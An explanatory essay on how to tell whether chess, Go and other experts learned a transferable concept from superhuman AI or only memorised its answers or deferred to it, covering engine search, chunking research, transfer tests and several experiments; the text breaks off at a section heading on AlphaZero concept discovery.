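# Have human experts learned a concept from AI, or only its answers?

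## In what ways can an AI make an expert better, and what counts as learning a concept?

Computer programs play chess and Go better than any human, and AI systems now rival or beat specialists in parts of medicine and mathematics. Experts who study these systems or work with them often improve. They can improve in three ways: by remembering the AI's answers, by grasping a principle that also works in new cases, or by learning when to defer to the AI. An expert's score may not show which of these happened.

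Suppose it is White's move in a chess game. Black has castled, and the king sits behind pawns on f7, g6 and h7 and a bishop on g7. White has advanced the pawn on the edge of the board to h5. Most club players would trade pawns on g6 to open a line for the rook. The AI's first choice is to push the pawn to h6, where it attacks the bishop and then stays. Three masters, Anna, Boris and Clara, reach this position in separate games, and all of them push the pawn to h6.

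Anna studied the position at home last month and remembers what the AI played. If one of Black's knights were on another square, she would have no move to suggest. She is relying on recall, which means she reproduces a move, line or answer that the AI gave for a case she has studied.

A concept is a unit of knowledge that guides correct action in cases a person has not studied. Boris uses one in a chess position he has never seen. He notices that a pawn on h6 covers g7 and leaves Black's king short of squares, so Black must keep a piece at home for the rest of the game to guard against mate on the back row. If the queens and rooks were about to be traded, he would not advance the pawn, because there would be no mate to threaten and the pawn would be captured, too far from White's other pieces to be defended.

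Clara plays correspondence chess, whose rules let players consult programs. The AI recommended the pawn push and she made it. She has followed its advice in several hundred games and rarely regretted it, but she could not say what the pawn is for. This is reliance, which means acting on the AI's advice because it has been right before, without understanding why it is right. Such reliance is reasonable. Clara may even have learned that the AI misjudges certain locked positions, and overrule it there, but then she has learned something about the AI and only indirectly about chess.

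One person can combine all three. A grandmaster may play fifteen moves from memory, choose middlegame moves using a principle learned from the same AI, and the next morning accept its evaluation of the endgame without understanding it. The boundaries between the three are also blurred. Anna memorized the push because she trusted its source, so her recall began as reliance, and if she keeps thinking about the move, her recall may turn into what Boris has. Because all of them make the same move, telling them apart requires tests designed for that purpose.

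### What a game engine computes

The AI in this example is an engine, a program that plays and evaluates positions in a game such as chess or Go. Engines depend on search, which means working out future moves and replies before choosing a move, as distinct from judging a position at sight. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched up to 200 million positions a second and scored them by rules that people had written. This method failed in Go because a player has around 250 legal moves at a turn, against about 35 in chess, and nobody could write a rule that reliably distinguished good positions from bad ones.

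DeepMind's AlphaGo got around the problem with neural networks, programs that learn from examples. It beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016. In move 37 of the second game against Lee, it placed a stone on the fifth line where a professional would hardly ever put one. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be strong. AlphaGo had started from records of human games, while its successors, AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) and AlphaZero (December 2017), started from only the rules. AlphaZero also played chess and the Japanese game shogi.

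AlphaZero's network takes in a position and puts out two things: a policy, which is a probability for each legal move, and a value *v*, a forecast of the result between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). The search uses both. At each position *s* that it passes through, it follows the move *a* with the highest total of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here P is the policy's probability for the move, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N(s) is the number of visits to the position, Q is the average value of the positions that the move has led to, and c is a constant. At first the right-hand term dominates, so the search tries moves with high P. As the search tries a move more often, that term shrinks and the move's selection depends increasingly on Q. After hundreds of such passes or more, the program plays the move that it has tried most often.

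In self-play training, the program plays many games against itself in this way. Training then adjusts *v* towards the actual result of each game, and the policy towards the share of visits that the search gave to each move. The network gradually learns to propose immediately the moves that previously only search had found, so the next round of search starts from better proposals. This process neither uses nor produces human explanations.

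The engine outputs a move, a line of expected play and a number. In Go the number is usually a win rate, which is *v* converted to a percentage by the formula (v + 1)/2. A win rate of 60% is an estimate that a player as strong as the engine would win about six games in ten from that position against an equal. If the best move keeps the rate at 60% and a player's choice lets it fall to 52%, the engine rates that choice eight percentage points worse. Chess engines mostly express the same kind of judgement in units of a pawn, and in both games the number comes without an explanation.

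DeepMind released neither AlphaGo nor AlphaZero to the public, but others built similar engines. Leela Zero, a volunteer project for Go, began in late 2017. Its chess offshoot, Leela Chess Zero, and Facebook's ELF OpenGo followed in 2018, and the programmer David Wu released KataGo in 2019. So for about two years, Go professionals could replay AlphaGo's published games but could not use an engine of comparable strength to analyze positions of their own.

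Chess players had used engines at home long before that, mainly to prepare openings. A grandmaster who knows next week's opponent uses an engine to work through the likely first fifteen or twenty moves, looks for a move the opponent won't have studied, and memorises what follows. The closest equivalent in Go is joseki, a standard local sequence, usually in a corner, that players learn by heart. Recall helps most in these parts of the game because the same positions keep coming back, but it can also mislead there. According to an old Go proverb, learning joseki makes a player two stones weaker (a stone is the unit of handicap), since a sequence can be correct in its corner and wrong for the rest of the board.

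### What it takes to have a concept

Boris clearly has something that Anna and Clara lack, but it is harder to say exactly what, and the available definitions differ slightly.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a study of AlphaZero, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) define a concept as a minimal unit of useful knowledge. They take successful transfer to another agent as the sign that something is a concept, and they went on to try this with chess grandmasters. Facts that improve no decision aren't useful, and a unit isn't minimal if a pupil has to absorb the whole board to benefit from it, because much of the board has nothing to do with the idea.

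A concept in this sense doesn't have to be expressed in words, and it has no name until someone gives it one. The later version of the work, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes the concepts as vectors, which are directions in the space of numbers that AlphaZero's network uses to represent a position. The method identifies them by convex optimisation, a standard technique for finding the best solution that meets a set of constraints.

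Read loosely, though, the definition is too broad. If Anna whispers her move to a friend, the friend plays that position better and something useful has passed from one agent to another, yet nobody would say that the friend has learned a concept. To exclude such cases, the definition must also require the pupil to improve in positions that were not part of the lesson. Psychologists of learning use the word "transfer" for applying what was learned in one set of cases to a different set, which Boris can do and Anna cannot.

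In 1982 the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a similar requirement, which he called the generality constraint. It holds that a person who can think that *a* is F must have the means to think that *a* is G, for every property G of which they have a conception. A second clause is usually added, that the person must also have the means to think that *b* is F, for every object *b* of which they have a conception. On this view, thoughts have parts, and a person who has the parts can recombine them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls the constraint influential and reports that many theorists count something as a concept only if it can be freely recombined, though others take a different approach.

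In chess, the constraint means that a player who can think that a white pawn on h6 shuts in Black's king should also be able to think that a black pawn on h3 shuts in White's king. The same player should be able to think other things about the h6 pawn, such as that it is weak or that it is worth giving up for a knight. Boris can do this, but Anna can't use parts of her knowledge of the push elsewhere.

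Probably no real expert could meet the constraint in its strong form. *The generality of particular thought* raises objections to two arguments for that form and defends a weaker one. A weaker form also suits expertise better. A radiologist may understand very well what a blurred edge means in a lung but have no idea what it means in a bone, and it would be odd to say that this radiologist lacks the concept altogether. But if the range of cases can be narrower or wider, having a concept is a matter of degree, and finding out how fully an expert has it requires measuring that range.

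Alison Hills, writing in 2016 about what it is to understand why something is so, gives a more practical list. Let *p* be "pushing to h6 is the best move" and *q* the reason, "the pawn will shut in the king and tie Black's pieces down". A person who understands why *p* can, by and large:

- follow someone else's explanation that *p* because of *q*, and give one in their own words;
- conclude that *p* on learning that *q*, and draw the matching conclusion in a similar case;
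- supply *q* on learning that *p*, and supply the right reason in a similar case.

Hills describes this as having the relation between the two "under your control", which requires more than a true belief that *p* because of *q*. Clara could hear the reason from a strong friend, believe it and repeat it accurately, but still not know what to do when Black's rook stands on a different square. Hills therefore holds that testimony alone does not supply understanding, although philosophers still argue over whether it can sometimes be enough.

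Engines give unusually thin testimony. A human coach says that *p* because of *q*. An engine gives *p*, a number for how much better *p* is than the alternatives, and a line of play that may depend on *q* but never states it. Someone who learns a concept from an engine has either found the reason without being told it or come to act on it without ever finding it. The second possibility is awkward for Hills's list, which does not separate drawing the right conclusion from giving the right explanation, because Boris might choose correctly in a hundred new positions and still be unable to explain his choices.

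### Stored patterns in chess

Psychological research on what chess masters know makes the line between Anna and Boris look less sharp than the example suggests. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed players a position from an unfamiliar master game for a few seconds and then asked them to rebuild it. *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998) reports that his grandmaster put 93% of the pieces on the right squares, while the weakest player placed barely half correctly. Yet de Groot found that the masters considered better moves than weaker players did, with no gross difference in how far ahead they searched or how many moves they considered.

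In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the experiment with a master, a good club player and a beginner, who each looked at a position for five seconds. From middle-game positions with about 25 pieces, the master replaced about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master's advantage disappeared, though Gobet notes that later work found strong players keep a small edge even then. The master's advantage therefore came mainly from seeing the board in chunks, familiar groups of pieces that he could store as single items, and not from a better memory in general. Chase and Simon located the edges of these chunks by timing him, assuming that a pause of more than two seconds between pieces marked the start of a new chunk. Three types of formation made up over three quarters of the master's chunks: chains of pawns,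 castled kings with their surroundings, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

In an extra set of nine positions, the master recognised four of the games within a second. He rebuilt those four positions with 83% accuracy and the other five with 79%. Recognising the game added almost nothing to the recall he got from knowing the kinds of formation that games contain.

In Chase and Simon's theory, as Gobet describes it, chunks suggest moves as well as aiding memory. Each familiar chunk is the "if" half of an if-then link whose "then" half is a move worth considering, and a master's intuition is a very large stock of these links. Masters are usually estimated to have some 50,000 chunks, within a range of 10,000 to 100,000, and learning them takes at least ten years according to the theory. AlphaZero's policy is similar in that a pattern immediately brings up candidate moves, which search then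 checks.

A chunk passes one test for being a concept that Anna's memory fails, because the same castled-king formation turns up in thousands of games and prompts a sensible move in positions the player has never met. But Gobet and Simon found that players remembered positions less well when they were mirrored, and concluded that each chunk holds a specific pattern on specific squares. A left-right flip preserves every attack and defence between the pieces, so someone who knew only those relations should hardly notice it. By Evans's standard, the masters' trouble with flipped boards is evidence against counting chunks as concepts.

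Gobet's own account, template theory, is a little further along. Chunks for positions that a player has met very often grow into templates, each with a fixed core of pieces and slots for what varies, such as where a certain knight stands, which plan fits, and which moves to look at. Because a slot works like a variable, the player no longer needs a separate memory for every arrangement, though each template still applies to only one type of position.

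Other accounts of expertise start from general knowledge. The psychologist Dennis Holding argued that masters remember the gist of a position, that their knowledge is more general than specific, and that they hold most of their principles for search and evaluation in words. Gobet objects that nobody had tested this theory systematically and that it is too loosely specified to build a working model from. Both complaints are fair, but they do not show that Holding was wrong about general knowledge. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* describes more recent work by David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang, who argue that familiar patterns cannot explain all of experts' memory advantage. They attribute part of it to strategic knowledge, which does not make one board look like another. Chase and Simon's own data contain a hint of this. In 11 of the 18 strongest attacks they identified in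 their positions, the master had grouped attacking pieces together. Often the only direct relation between these pieces was that they were converging on the same king.

Expert knowledge most plausibly lies on a continuum. It starts with a single remembered position, followed by chunks tied to their squares, then templates with slots, and, much further along, a principle that a player can also apply on the other side of the board. A somewhat better question than whether an expert has learned a concept is therefore how far the expert's knowledge reaches beyond the studied cases. A player who has absorbed ten thousand engine moves may have learned only many narrow chunks, which researchers could mistake for a principle as long as the positions stay familiar.

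### Skill without an explanation

De Groot distinguished knowledge that masters can put into words from "intuitive experience" that they cannot. If De Groot was right, asking Boris for his reasons is a poor way to find out what he knows. The usual example of such skill comes from poultry farming.

Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males on the first day, because males need feed but don't lay eggs. Professional sexers turn each chick over, glance at a bead of tissue the size of a pinhead and decide. They sort about a thousand chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, reports that in many cases they say they have no idea how they do it. One sexer recalled a colleague saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel".

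The legend that chick sexers can't say what they see is slightly exaggerated. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed professionals, some of whom described males as "round" and females as "pointy". But the sexers mostly talked about matching "types". One counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard of over a thousand. None could remember a teacher showing them a simple diagram. They had learned by sexing live birds while an expert checked the results. By their own estimates, they took two or three months to reach 95% accuracy and two to six years to reach their peak, with the later years spent mostly on rare types.

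Biederman and Shiffrar watched a man who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, had him circle the critical spot on a set of photographs, and noticed that the bead bulged outwards in males and was flat or hollow in females. They then tested whether learning this contrast was enough to let novices sex chicks. Thirty-six students and academics with no experience of chick sexing sorted 18 pictures without being told which answers were right. One group then spent about a minute reading instructions on where to look and what shape to look for, and sorted the pictures again in a new order. Their accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%, while a group without the instructions went from 59% to 54%. Five professionals, who averaged 24 years of full-time work, scored 72% on the same pictures.

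The comparison overstates the novices' skill relative to the professionals'. The pictures overrepresented rare and difficult types, and a sexer with a live bird can press on the bead and watch it change shape, which is impossible with a photograph. Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that their trainees could match professionals on the job. The pattern of errors is more informative than the averages. The correlation between the novices' and the professionals' accuracy from picture to picture rose from 0.21 before instruction to 0.82 afterwards. After one minute with the text, the novices tended to get much the same pictures right and wrong as professionals who had learned over years without any such text.

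The sexers' apprenticeship looks much like study with an engine. The learner makes a choice, hears whether it was right but not why, and goes on to the next case. Sexers trained this way can classify birds that nobody has seen before, so by the definition that fits Boris they have a concept, though many of them could not state it. Horsey argues that they still rely on separate cues, which they cannot identify by introspection. A person can therefore have a concept without being able to explain it, and an expert who cannot say why an engine's move is good may still have learned from the engine what makes such moves good.

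Explanation is not sufficient either. The instruction sheet worked because its readers could already tell a bulge from a hollow. If it had used a term they could not apply, they would only have learned a sentence to repeat, as Clara might from her friend's remark about the king. People can also be sincerely wrong about how their own skills work. In experiments on reading that Horsey cites, people asked whether a word named a flower often said yes when shown "rows". This suggests that they were turning letters into sounds without knowing it, though most of us have the impression that we take in familiar words whole. In the same way, a grandmaster could give a clear explanation of an engine's move even though some cue missing from that explanation had settled the choice.

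A skill is much quicker to teach when it can be explained. Horsey relates that when Britain needed aircraft spotters in 1940, it had a few enthusiasts who could name a plane at a glance but did not know how they had learned to do it or how to teach it. The new training centres had to work out their methods partly by trial and error.

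## Which tests separate recall, concept and reliance?

To tell Anna, Boris and Clara apart, a researcher has to change something, such as the position, the advice or the time since the lesson, and see whose play gets worse. Eight signs can help, but any of them can mislead if used alone.

### New positions, lures and broken lines

The clearest sign that an expert has learned a concept is success in new cases on an unaided test, where the expert cannot consult the AI. Boris should choose better moves than he did before he studied with the engine. Anna has no stored answer for a new position and Clara has no engine to ask, so both should play about as well as they did before. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) and *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) both found that people's scores with AI help overestimate what they can then do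 alone, so the test has to exclude the engine.

Boris could pass this test for other reasons. He may have known the idea for years, or the "new" positions may be so close to the studied ones that a stored chunk covers them. Failure is ambiguous too, because the expert may never have learned the lesson. Dinsmore, Baggetta and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of Initial Learning, Problem Features, Prior Knowledge, and Pattern Recognition*, asked 178 people to read and summarise a problem and later to solve the identical one. Nearly 11% could not, and without that check they would have seemed to have learned something and failed to transfer it. Schwartz, Bransford and Sears (2005), in *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, argue more broadly that the classic definition of transfer tends to misdiagnose important forms of knowing. They distinguish what people carry out of a situation from what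 they carry into one. A player who fails today's test might still learn the next lesson faster than someone who never had the first.

A lure is a test case that resembles a studied one but calls for a different answer. In the h6 example, a good lure keeps Black's castled king and the pawns around it but lets Black trade queens and rooks on the next move. Anna sees the familiar setup, pushes the pawn and loses it. Boris sees the trades coming and plays something else. Clara, without her engine, plays no better or worse than she always did.

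Psychologists call Anna's error negative transfer. Dinsmore and colleagues define it as applying concepts from one problem to another that isn't analogous. They argue that success in new cases shows transfer only if the person also knows when not to apply what they learned. Few researchers check for this. Of 43 transfer studies from 2003 to 2009 in a review that Dinsmore and colleagues cite, only two mentioned negative transfer.

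Lures can also give misleading results. If most of the familiar-looking positions in a test are lures, an expert can pass by distrusting anything familiar, so the researcher has to mix them with positions where the studied move is right. If Anna has a very exact memory, she may notice that one rook has moved, treat the position as unknown and avoid the trap without understanding it. Boris may have the concept but fail a lure because he has not yet learned the concept's limits, which is a common stage in learning.

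The third sign is a sound reply when an opponent leaves the known line. Suppose Anna has memorised fifteen moves of an opening, and on move nine her opponent plays something the engine never recommended. Her remaining six moves are now useless, but Boris knows what the earlier moves were for and can work out a reply. Shin, Kim and colleagues used this sign, among others, to test whether Go professionals had merely memorised AI moves in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*. However, an opponent who leaves the engine's line has often made a mistake, and a strong player can punish some mistakes, such as leaving a knight free to capture, without having learned anything from an engine. The test should therefore compare players' replies with how well the same players answered similar deviations before they had the engine.

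### Wrong advice

The researcher can also leave the engine on but have it display a poor move as its first choice. Clara should play the poor move. Boris should often reject it because it conflicts with a reason he holds. Anna can reject it in a position she has studied, but she has little basis for doing so in a new one.

Someone who refuses all advice will also refuse bad advice, so this test should be paired with one in which the advice is good. Clara might also refuse only because the position is locked and she has learned to overrule the engine in locked positions.

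It is sometimes sensible to accept advice that turns out to be wrong. Suppose the engine is right in 99% of positions and Boris in 75%, and that their errors are independent. The engine is right and Boris wrong in 0.99 × 0.25, or about 25%, of positions. The reverse happens in 0.01 × 0.75, or 0.75%. When exactly one of them is right, it is the engine 33 times out of 34. Boris may therefore defer even when he understands the position, and he would score badly on a test full of planted errors for following a policy that works well outside the laboratory. A researcher can avoid this problem by having him write down his own move before he sees the engine's.

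### Delay, explanation, teaching and new uses

After a few months Anna will have forgotten some of her memorized moves unless she rehearses them, whereas Boris can work out a forgotten move from the reason for it. Clara's trust in the AI may last for years without helping her on an unaided test. But many people remember isolated facts for decades, so remembering studied answers well isn't evidence of having learned a concept.

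*Specificity and Transfer of Learning*, by Healy and Wohldmann, describes typing experiments with a better design. People typed 64 four-digit numbers five times each, then took a test on those numbers and on new ones. They typed the digits after the first one faster in the old numbers than in the new ones, so they had learned something about those particular sequences. On a second test three months later, people who had practised in between on the same keypad, or had only imagined doing so, had kept their speed on the old numbers and become faster on new ones. They had both a memory of particular sequences and a general skill, but only the new numbers gave evidence of the skill. A delayed test of chess players would also need both old and new positions.

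A player's explanation is a weaker sign that they have learned a concept than it seems, since the chick sexers had a skill they could not explain and Clara can repeat a reason she cannot use. A player can answer "Why is h6 good?" by repeating a reason they were given. "What would have to be different for h6 to be bad?" is harder to answer from memory, and the researcher can check the answer by setting up the position the player describes.

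A further test is to have each of them teach. Boris's pupils should improve even in positions he never showed them, Anna's should improve only in the positions she taught, and Clara's will learn to ask the engine. A gifted pupil can make the result misleading, because someone who sees enough of Anna's memorised examples may work out a principle that Anna never found. A poor result can also mislead, because Boris may be a bad teacher or may have a skill he can't put into words.

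The last sign that a player has learned a concept is that he applies it in a way the AI never showed. If Boris starts using the idea with the black pieces, or in an opening he never studied with the engine, neither memory of the engine's moves nor trust in its advice explains it. But it is hard to rule out that he saw the idea elsewhere. People also publish their successes, so a player who tries an idea in fifty games and annotates the three that went well will look more inventive than he is. Few players will find a new application within the span of a study, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that a player hasn't learned the concept.

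### Three experts under five conditions

The numbers in this table are invented. Before studying with the engine, each player chose the right move in 40% of positions for each kind of position. The table gives the percentages afterwards.

| Condition | Anna (recall) | Boris (concept) | Clara (reliance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied cases, no AI | 90 | 90 | 40 |
| New cases, no AI | 40 | 75 | 40 |
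| Lures, no AI | 15 | 70 | 40 |
| New cases, correct advice | 55 | 90 | 94 |
| New cases, planted wrong advice | 30 | 70 | 4 |

Anna and Boris both score 90 on the studied cases. Adding more studied cases would make that figure more precise but wouldn't separate them. Testing them on new cases without the AI does, but Anna and Clara both score 40 on that test. Boris and Clara score nearly the same when given correct advice, so anyone who tested experts only with a reliable AI at hand could mistake reliance for understanding.

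On the lures, Anna drops to 15, well below where she started, because the engine's answers now mislead her. If Boris's 75 on new cases had come from many narrow chunks, he should have dropped too.

The two advice conditions measure something that neither gives alone. Let *u* be a player's score on new cases without the AI. Two fractions then describe how the player treats advice:

- a = (score with correct advice − u) / (100 − u), the share of their own errors that good advice corrects;
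- b = (u − score with wrong advice) / u, the share of their own right answers that bad advice spoils.

Clara's *a* and *b* are both 0.90, so she takes good and bad advice equally often. Anna's are both 0.25, so she takes less advice than Clara but is no better at telling good from bad. Boris's *a* is 0.60 and his *b* is about 0.07. He accepts good advice far more often than bad, which he could not do without some way of judging the positions himself.

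Real scores will be harder to interpret. An expert who has the concept for half of the new positions and not for the rest would score about 57, and so would one who has a weak version of it for all of them. To tell them apart, the researcher has to sort the positions by type. Small tests are also very noisy. With four new positions, a player whose true rate is still 40% will get at least three right about 18% of the time. With twenty positions, the same player will get at least fifteen right less than 0.2% of the time.

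### How much of the improvement came from the lesson

Boris's rise from 40 to 75 would not all be due to the engine if he had also warmed up, got used to the format of the test or received an easier second set of positions. A control group deals with this. The transfer gain is the improvement on new unaided cases among those taught, minus the improvement of a control group taught something unrelated:

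transfer gain = (T_after − T_before) − (C_after − C_before)

Here T is the average score of the taught group and C is that of the control group, both on new cases without the AI. If the taught players improve from 40% to 62% and the controls from 40% to 47%, the gain is 22 − 7 = 15 percentage points. The controls' lesson should be equally long and engaging, or the measured gain will include the effects of extra effort as well as what the engine taught. If the researcher assigns players to the groups at random, the groups start at the same level on average, and their scores after the lessons can be compared without a first test.

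The result of a transfer test depends on the baseline. Healy and Wohldmann point out that researchers have used pretest performance, performance during training and the performance of untrained people. A comparison with the start of training is lenient because it counts partial transfer as transfer. A comparison with the end of training tests whether everything the person learned carries over, so a player can pass the first comparison and fail the second with the same answers.

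### Matches and losses

All of this assumes that a choice is either right or wrong, and in chess and Go most choices are somewhere in between. The simplest score is the agreement rate, the share of an expert's choices that match the AI's first choice. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, object that it wastes information, because two moves that differ from the AI's count as equally bad even if one is nearly as good as the AI's and the other throws the game away. They measure decision quality, which is how little a choice loses, by the AI's own evaluation, compared with the AI's best choice. For a move in position *S* the loss is

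Δ = V(S after the AI's move) − V(S after the human's move)

where V is the AI's evaluation for the player who is choosing. A Δ of zero means that the human's move was as good as the AI's, and the larger Δ is, the worse the choice.

Agreement rate and average loss of win rate can rank players in opposite orders. Suppose one player matches the engine on five moves out of ten and loses 12 percentage points of win rate on each of the others, while a second matches it on three and loses one point on each of the other seven. The first has the higher agreement rate, 50% against 30%, but loses 6 points a move on average against the second's 0.7, so the second is plainly the better player. Agreement also favours the wrong kind of learner, because Anna and Clara reproduce the engine's exact choice whenever they can, whereas Boris may find a different move that serves the same purpose.

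Decision quality is the better score, but it doesn't show how a player found the move. Shin and colleagues used a smaller Δ as the sign of learning in professionals' games, and also to detect a professional who had cheated with an AI's help. The evaluation also assumes play as strong as the engine's, so it can rate a move highly even if it wins only when a human then finds ten more hard moves. When a game is nearly decided, even a serious mistake may barely lower the win rate. Forced moves, such as an obvious recapture, reduce everyone's average loss. To measure a concept, a researcher should therefore score positions where the concept matters and the choice is open, instead of averaging over whole games.

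### How new a case must be

Moving one irrelevant pawn makes a position technically new, but Anna could still solve it from memory. Psychologists distinguish near transfer, to cases much like the studied ones, from far transfer, to very different ones. *A Special Issue Introduction*, on applications of cognitive psychology in education, treats near transfer as evidence of retention and far transfer as evidence of conceptual understanding. But "far" can mean several things. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) argue that this vagueness is why a century of argument has not settled whether far transfer occurs, and they replace the single scale with nine dimensions.

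Six of these concern the context. *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, explains them with classroom examples, and they fit chess as well:

| Context | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | another castled king in the same opening | a different game, such as shogi |
| Physical | the training room | a tournament hall |
| Temporal | the same afternoon | a year later |
| Functional | a practice puzzle | a game for prize money |
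| Social | alone | deciding with a team |
| Modality | a diagram on a screen | moves read aloud, with no board |

Knowledge domain matters most for separating Anna from Boris. Changing the location doesn't reliably separate them, because Anna can remember a move anywhere, and if she struggles in a tournament hall, Boris may too. A test can differ greatly from the training on the other five dimensions and still measure only recall.

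The other three dimensions concern the content of what a person learned: the kind of skill, the kind of change in performance, and the demands on memory. According to *Transfer*, the memory demands are to recognise that earlier knowledge is relevant, recall it and then apply it. Readers of a puzzle book don't have to do the first step themselves, because they already know there is something to find. In a real game, nobody tells Boris this at move 23, so a player who solves every puzzle on a theme may still miss it during a game.

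Within a domain, it helps to distinguish surface from structure. In chess, the surface is which pieces stand where, and the structure is the relations that make a move good. If a test position shares both with a studied one, memory is enough to solve it. If it shares the structure but looks different, as when the colours are swapped or the same attack arises from another opening, only the concept helps. If it shares the surface but not the structure, it is a lure for players relying on memory. Using the second and third kinds together is far more informative than using many positions of the first kind. Gobet and Simon's players remembered mirrored positions less well, which suggests that even a left-right flip makes a position somewhat newer to a human than its structure would imply.

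A case can also be too new to be useful, because a test on bones would miss what the radiologist knows about blurred edges in lungs. A case should be different enough from the expert's remembered examples that recall won't help, but still within the range where the AI's idea holds. Because nobody knows either boundary in advance, the best design uses a series of cases increasingly far from those examples. The point where the expert's score falls back to the baseline shows how broadly they can apply what they learned. Barnett and Ceci's warning that it is misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer applies here as well.

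### Teaching people strategies that machines found

Two groups of psychologists have taught machine-found strategies to people under controlled conditions. The researchers paid members of the public, not experts, to play unfamiliar games online. This made the studies less realistic but better controlled, since nobody could have known the strategy beforehand or studied it elsewhere.

Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies*, used a game called Web of Cash. The player moves a spider three steps from the centre of a web to its edge, gaining or losing up to $4 on the first step, $8 on the second and $48 on the third. The values are hidden at first, and revealing one costs $1. The researchers' program calculated that the best plan is to check the final destinations first and, on finding a +$48, go there without checking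 anything along the way.

Because each click reveals a piece of the player's planning, the program could grade the planning separately from the move. It scored each click *c*, given what the player knew so far, *b*, by

loss(b,c) = max Q(b,c′) − Q(b,c)

where Q is the expected value of making that click and planning optimally afterwards, and the maximum is over all the clicks *c′* available. This is the same idea as decision quality, applied to thinking instead of moving. After a poor click the player had to wait, longer for a larger loss, and saw which squares would have been better to inspect. A second group got feedback only on the first move, such as "You should have moved left", and a third got none.

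The first experiment had 151 participants, who played 10 practice rounds and then 20 test rounds without feedback, with new values each time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is optimal, the group with feedback on planning averaged 94.4, the group with no feedback 77.0 and the group with feedback on moves 73.5. Feedback on moves, the closest of the three to what a game engine provides, taught people nothing measurable here. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, found a related pattern in two other games. AI explanations of the current state correlated with better unaided play later, and being told the next action correlated with worse.

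Callaway and colleagues then moved the test further from the lesson:

- In a flight-planning game with five steps instead of three and a higher price for information, those who had received feedback on their planning scored 74.6, against 57.0 for feedback on moves and 57.5 for none.
- When another set of people took that test at least a day after training, the scores were 81.2, 49.0 and 57.6.
- In a road-trip task, people typed city names into a search engine to find cheap hotels and had to finish in a city with an airport, where prices varied most. The scores were 52.2, 48.8 and 43.9, and a control group that had watched a video on an unrelated planning technique scored 42.4.

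The last comparison, which had no pretest, shows a modest transfer gain of about 10 points over the video group. The lead over the group that received feedback on moves was small enough to be chance. The researchers also helped participants with the recognition step. Before the road-trip task, they told everyone that Web of Cash was a metaphor for life and asked how its lesson might apply to planning a trip. They think their estimate is probably an upper bound on real-world transfer.

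These results rule out recall of particular answers, because the values changed every round, and reliance, because nobody had the tutor during the test. In a further experiment, people kept using the taught strategy in a setting where it was no longer especially effective, though not particularly harmful either. Callaway and colleagues conclude that people had learned a concrete planning strategy but had not gained insight into the structure of the environment. In the terms used above, the participants passed on new cases but failed on a mild lure, showing little idea of where the strategy stops working.

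Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested whether a strategy discovered by a machine survives after the machine is gone. Their 1,155 participants made ten moves through a network of points, where each link gained or lost money. Players who always took the best immediate link could earn at most 2,000, while those who first accepted three losses of 50 reached links worth 400 each and could earn up to 2,650. People dislike early losses, and none of the 195 humans in the first generation found the better strategy. A small neural network found it after about five minutes of training.

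The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of them, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. Each player in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one, watched that player solve four networks and copied the moves. They then solved four new networks alone, which the next generation could watch. No participant saw the same network twice, so memorising a path could not help.

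In the first generation of learners, 90% chose to copy a machine. The machines' strategy lasted to the final generation in nine of the 15 populations that started with machines. Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered it, and four others learned it from that person. In later generations, people in the populations that started with machines earned on average about 309 points more per network than people in the all-human populations. The lead was still 229 points in the last generation, which was four steps removed from any machine.

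This experiment also tests teaching without words. Participants wrote down how they played, but the next generation never saw the notes. After watching a demonstrator, 39.8% of learners in the populations that had started with machines described accepting losses on purpose, up from 2.7% beforehand, compared with 1.9% in the all-human populations. So a large minority could state a principle that nobody had told them. Brinkmann and colleagues also found that people's moves matched the machine's more often, but that alone would have been much weaker evidence than the points and the notes.

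The results are weaker than "nine of 15" suggests, for two reasons. A generation counted as having the strategy if its best player averaged more than 2,000 points, so one good learner among its eight players was enough. The test also contained no lures, because before the experiment the researchers removed the roughly 9% of networks in which taking immediate gains beat seeking losses. In every remaining network, the crude rule "take the losses first" did at least as well as taking immediate gains, so people who understood why early losses led to higher scores had no chance to show it by refusing losses when that was the better choice. Brinkmann and colleagues report that the difficulty of the strategy mattered a great deal. In pilot experiments, people found simple strategies without any machine, but could not learn or pass on strategies that needed long and exact sequences of moves.

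## Did chess grandmasters learn new concepts from AlphaZero?

The pawn push to h6 that Anna, Boris and Clara all made is one of AlphaZero's ideas. Chess masters who went through its games singled it out as the "march of the rook's pawn", according to *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026). But people can miss ideas when they read an engine's games. Schut and colleagues therefore searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that human games do not contain, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. Their study, posted as a preprint in 2023 and published in *PNAS* in 2025, is probably the most direct test so far of whether experts can learn a concept from a superhuman AI.

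### Finding a concept in the network

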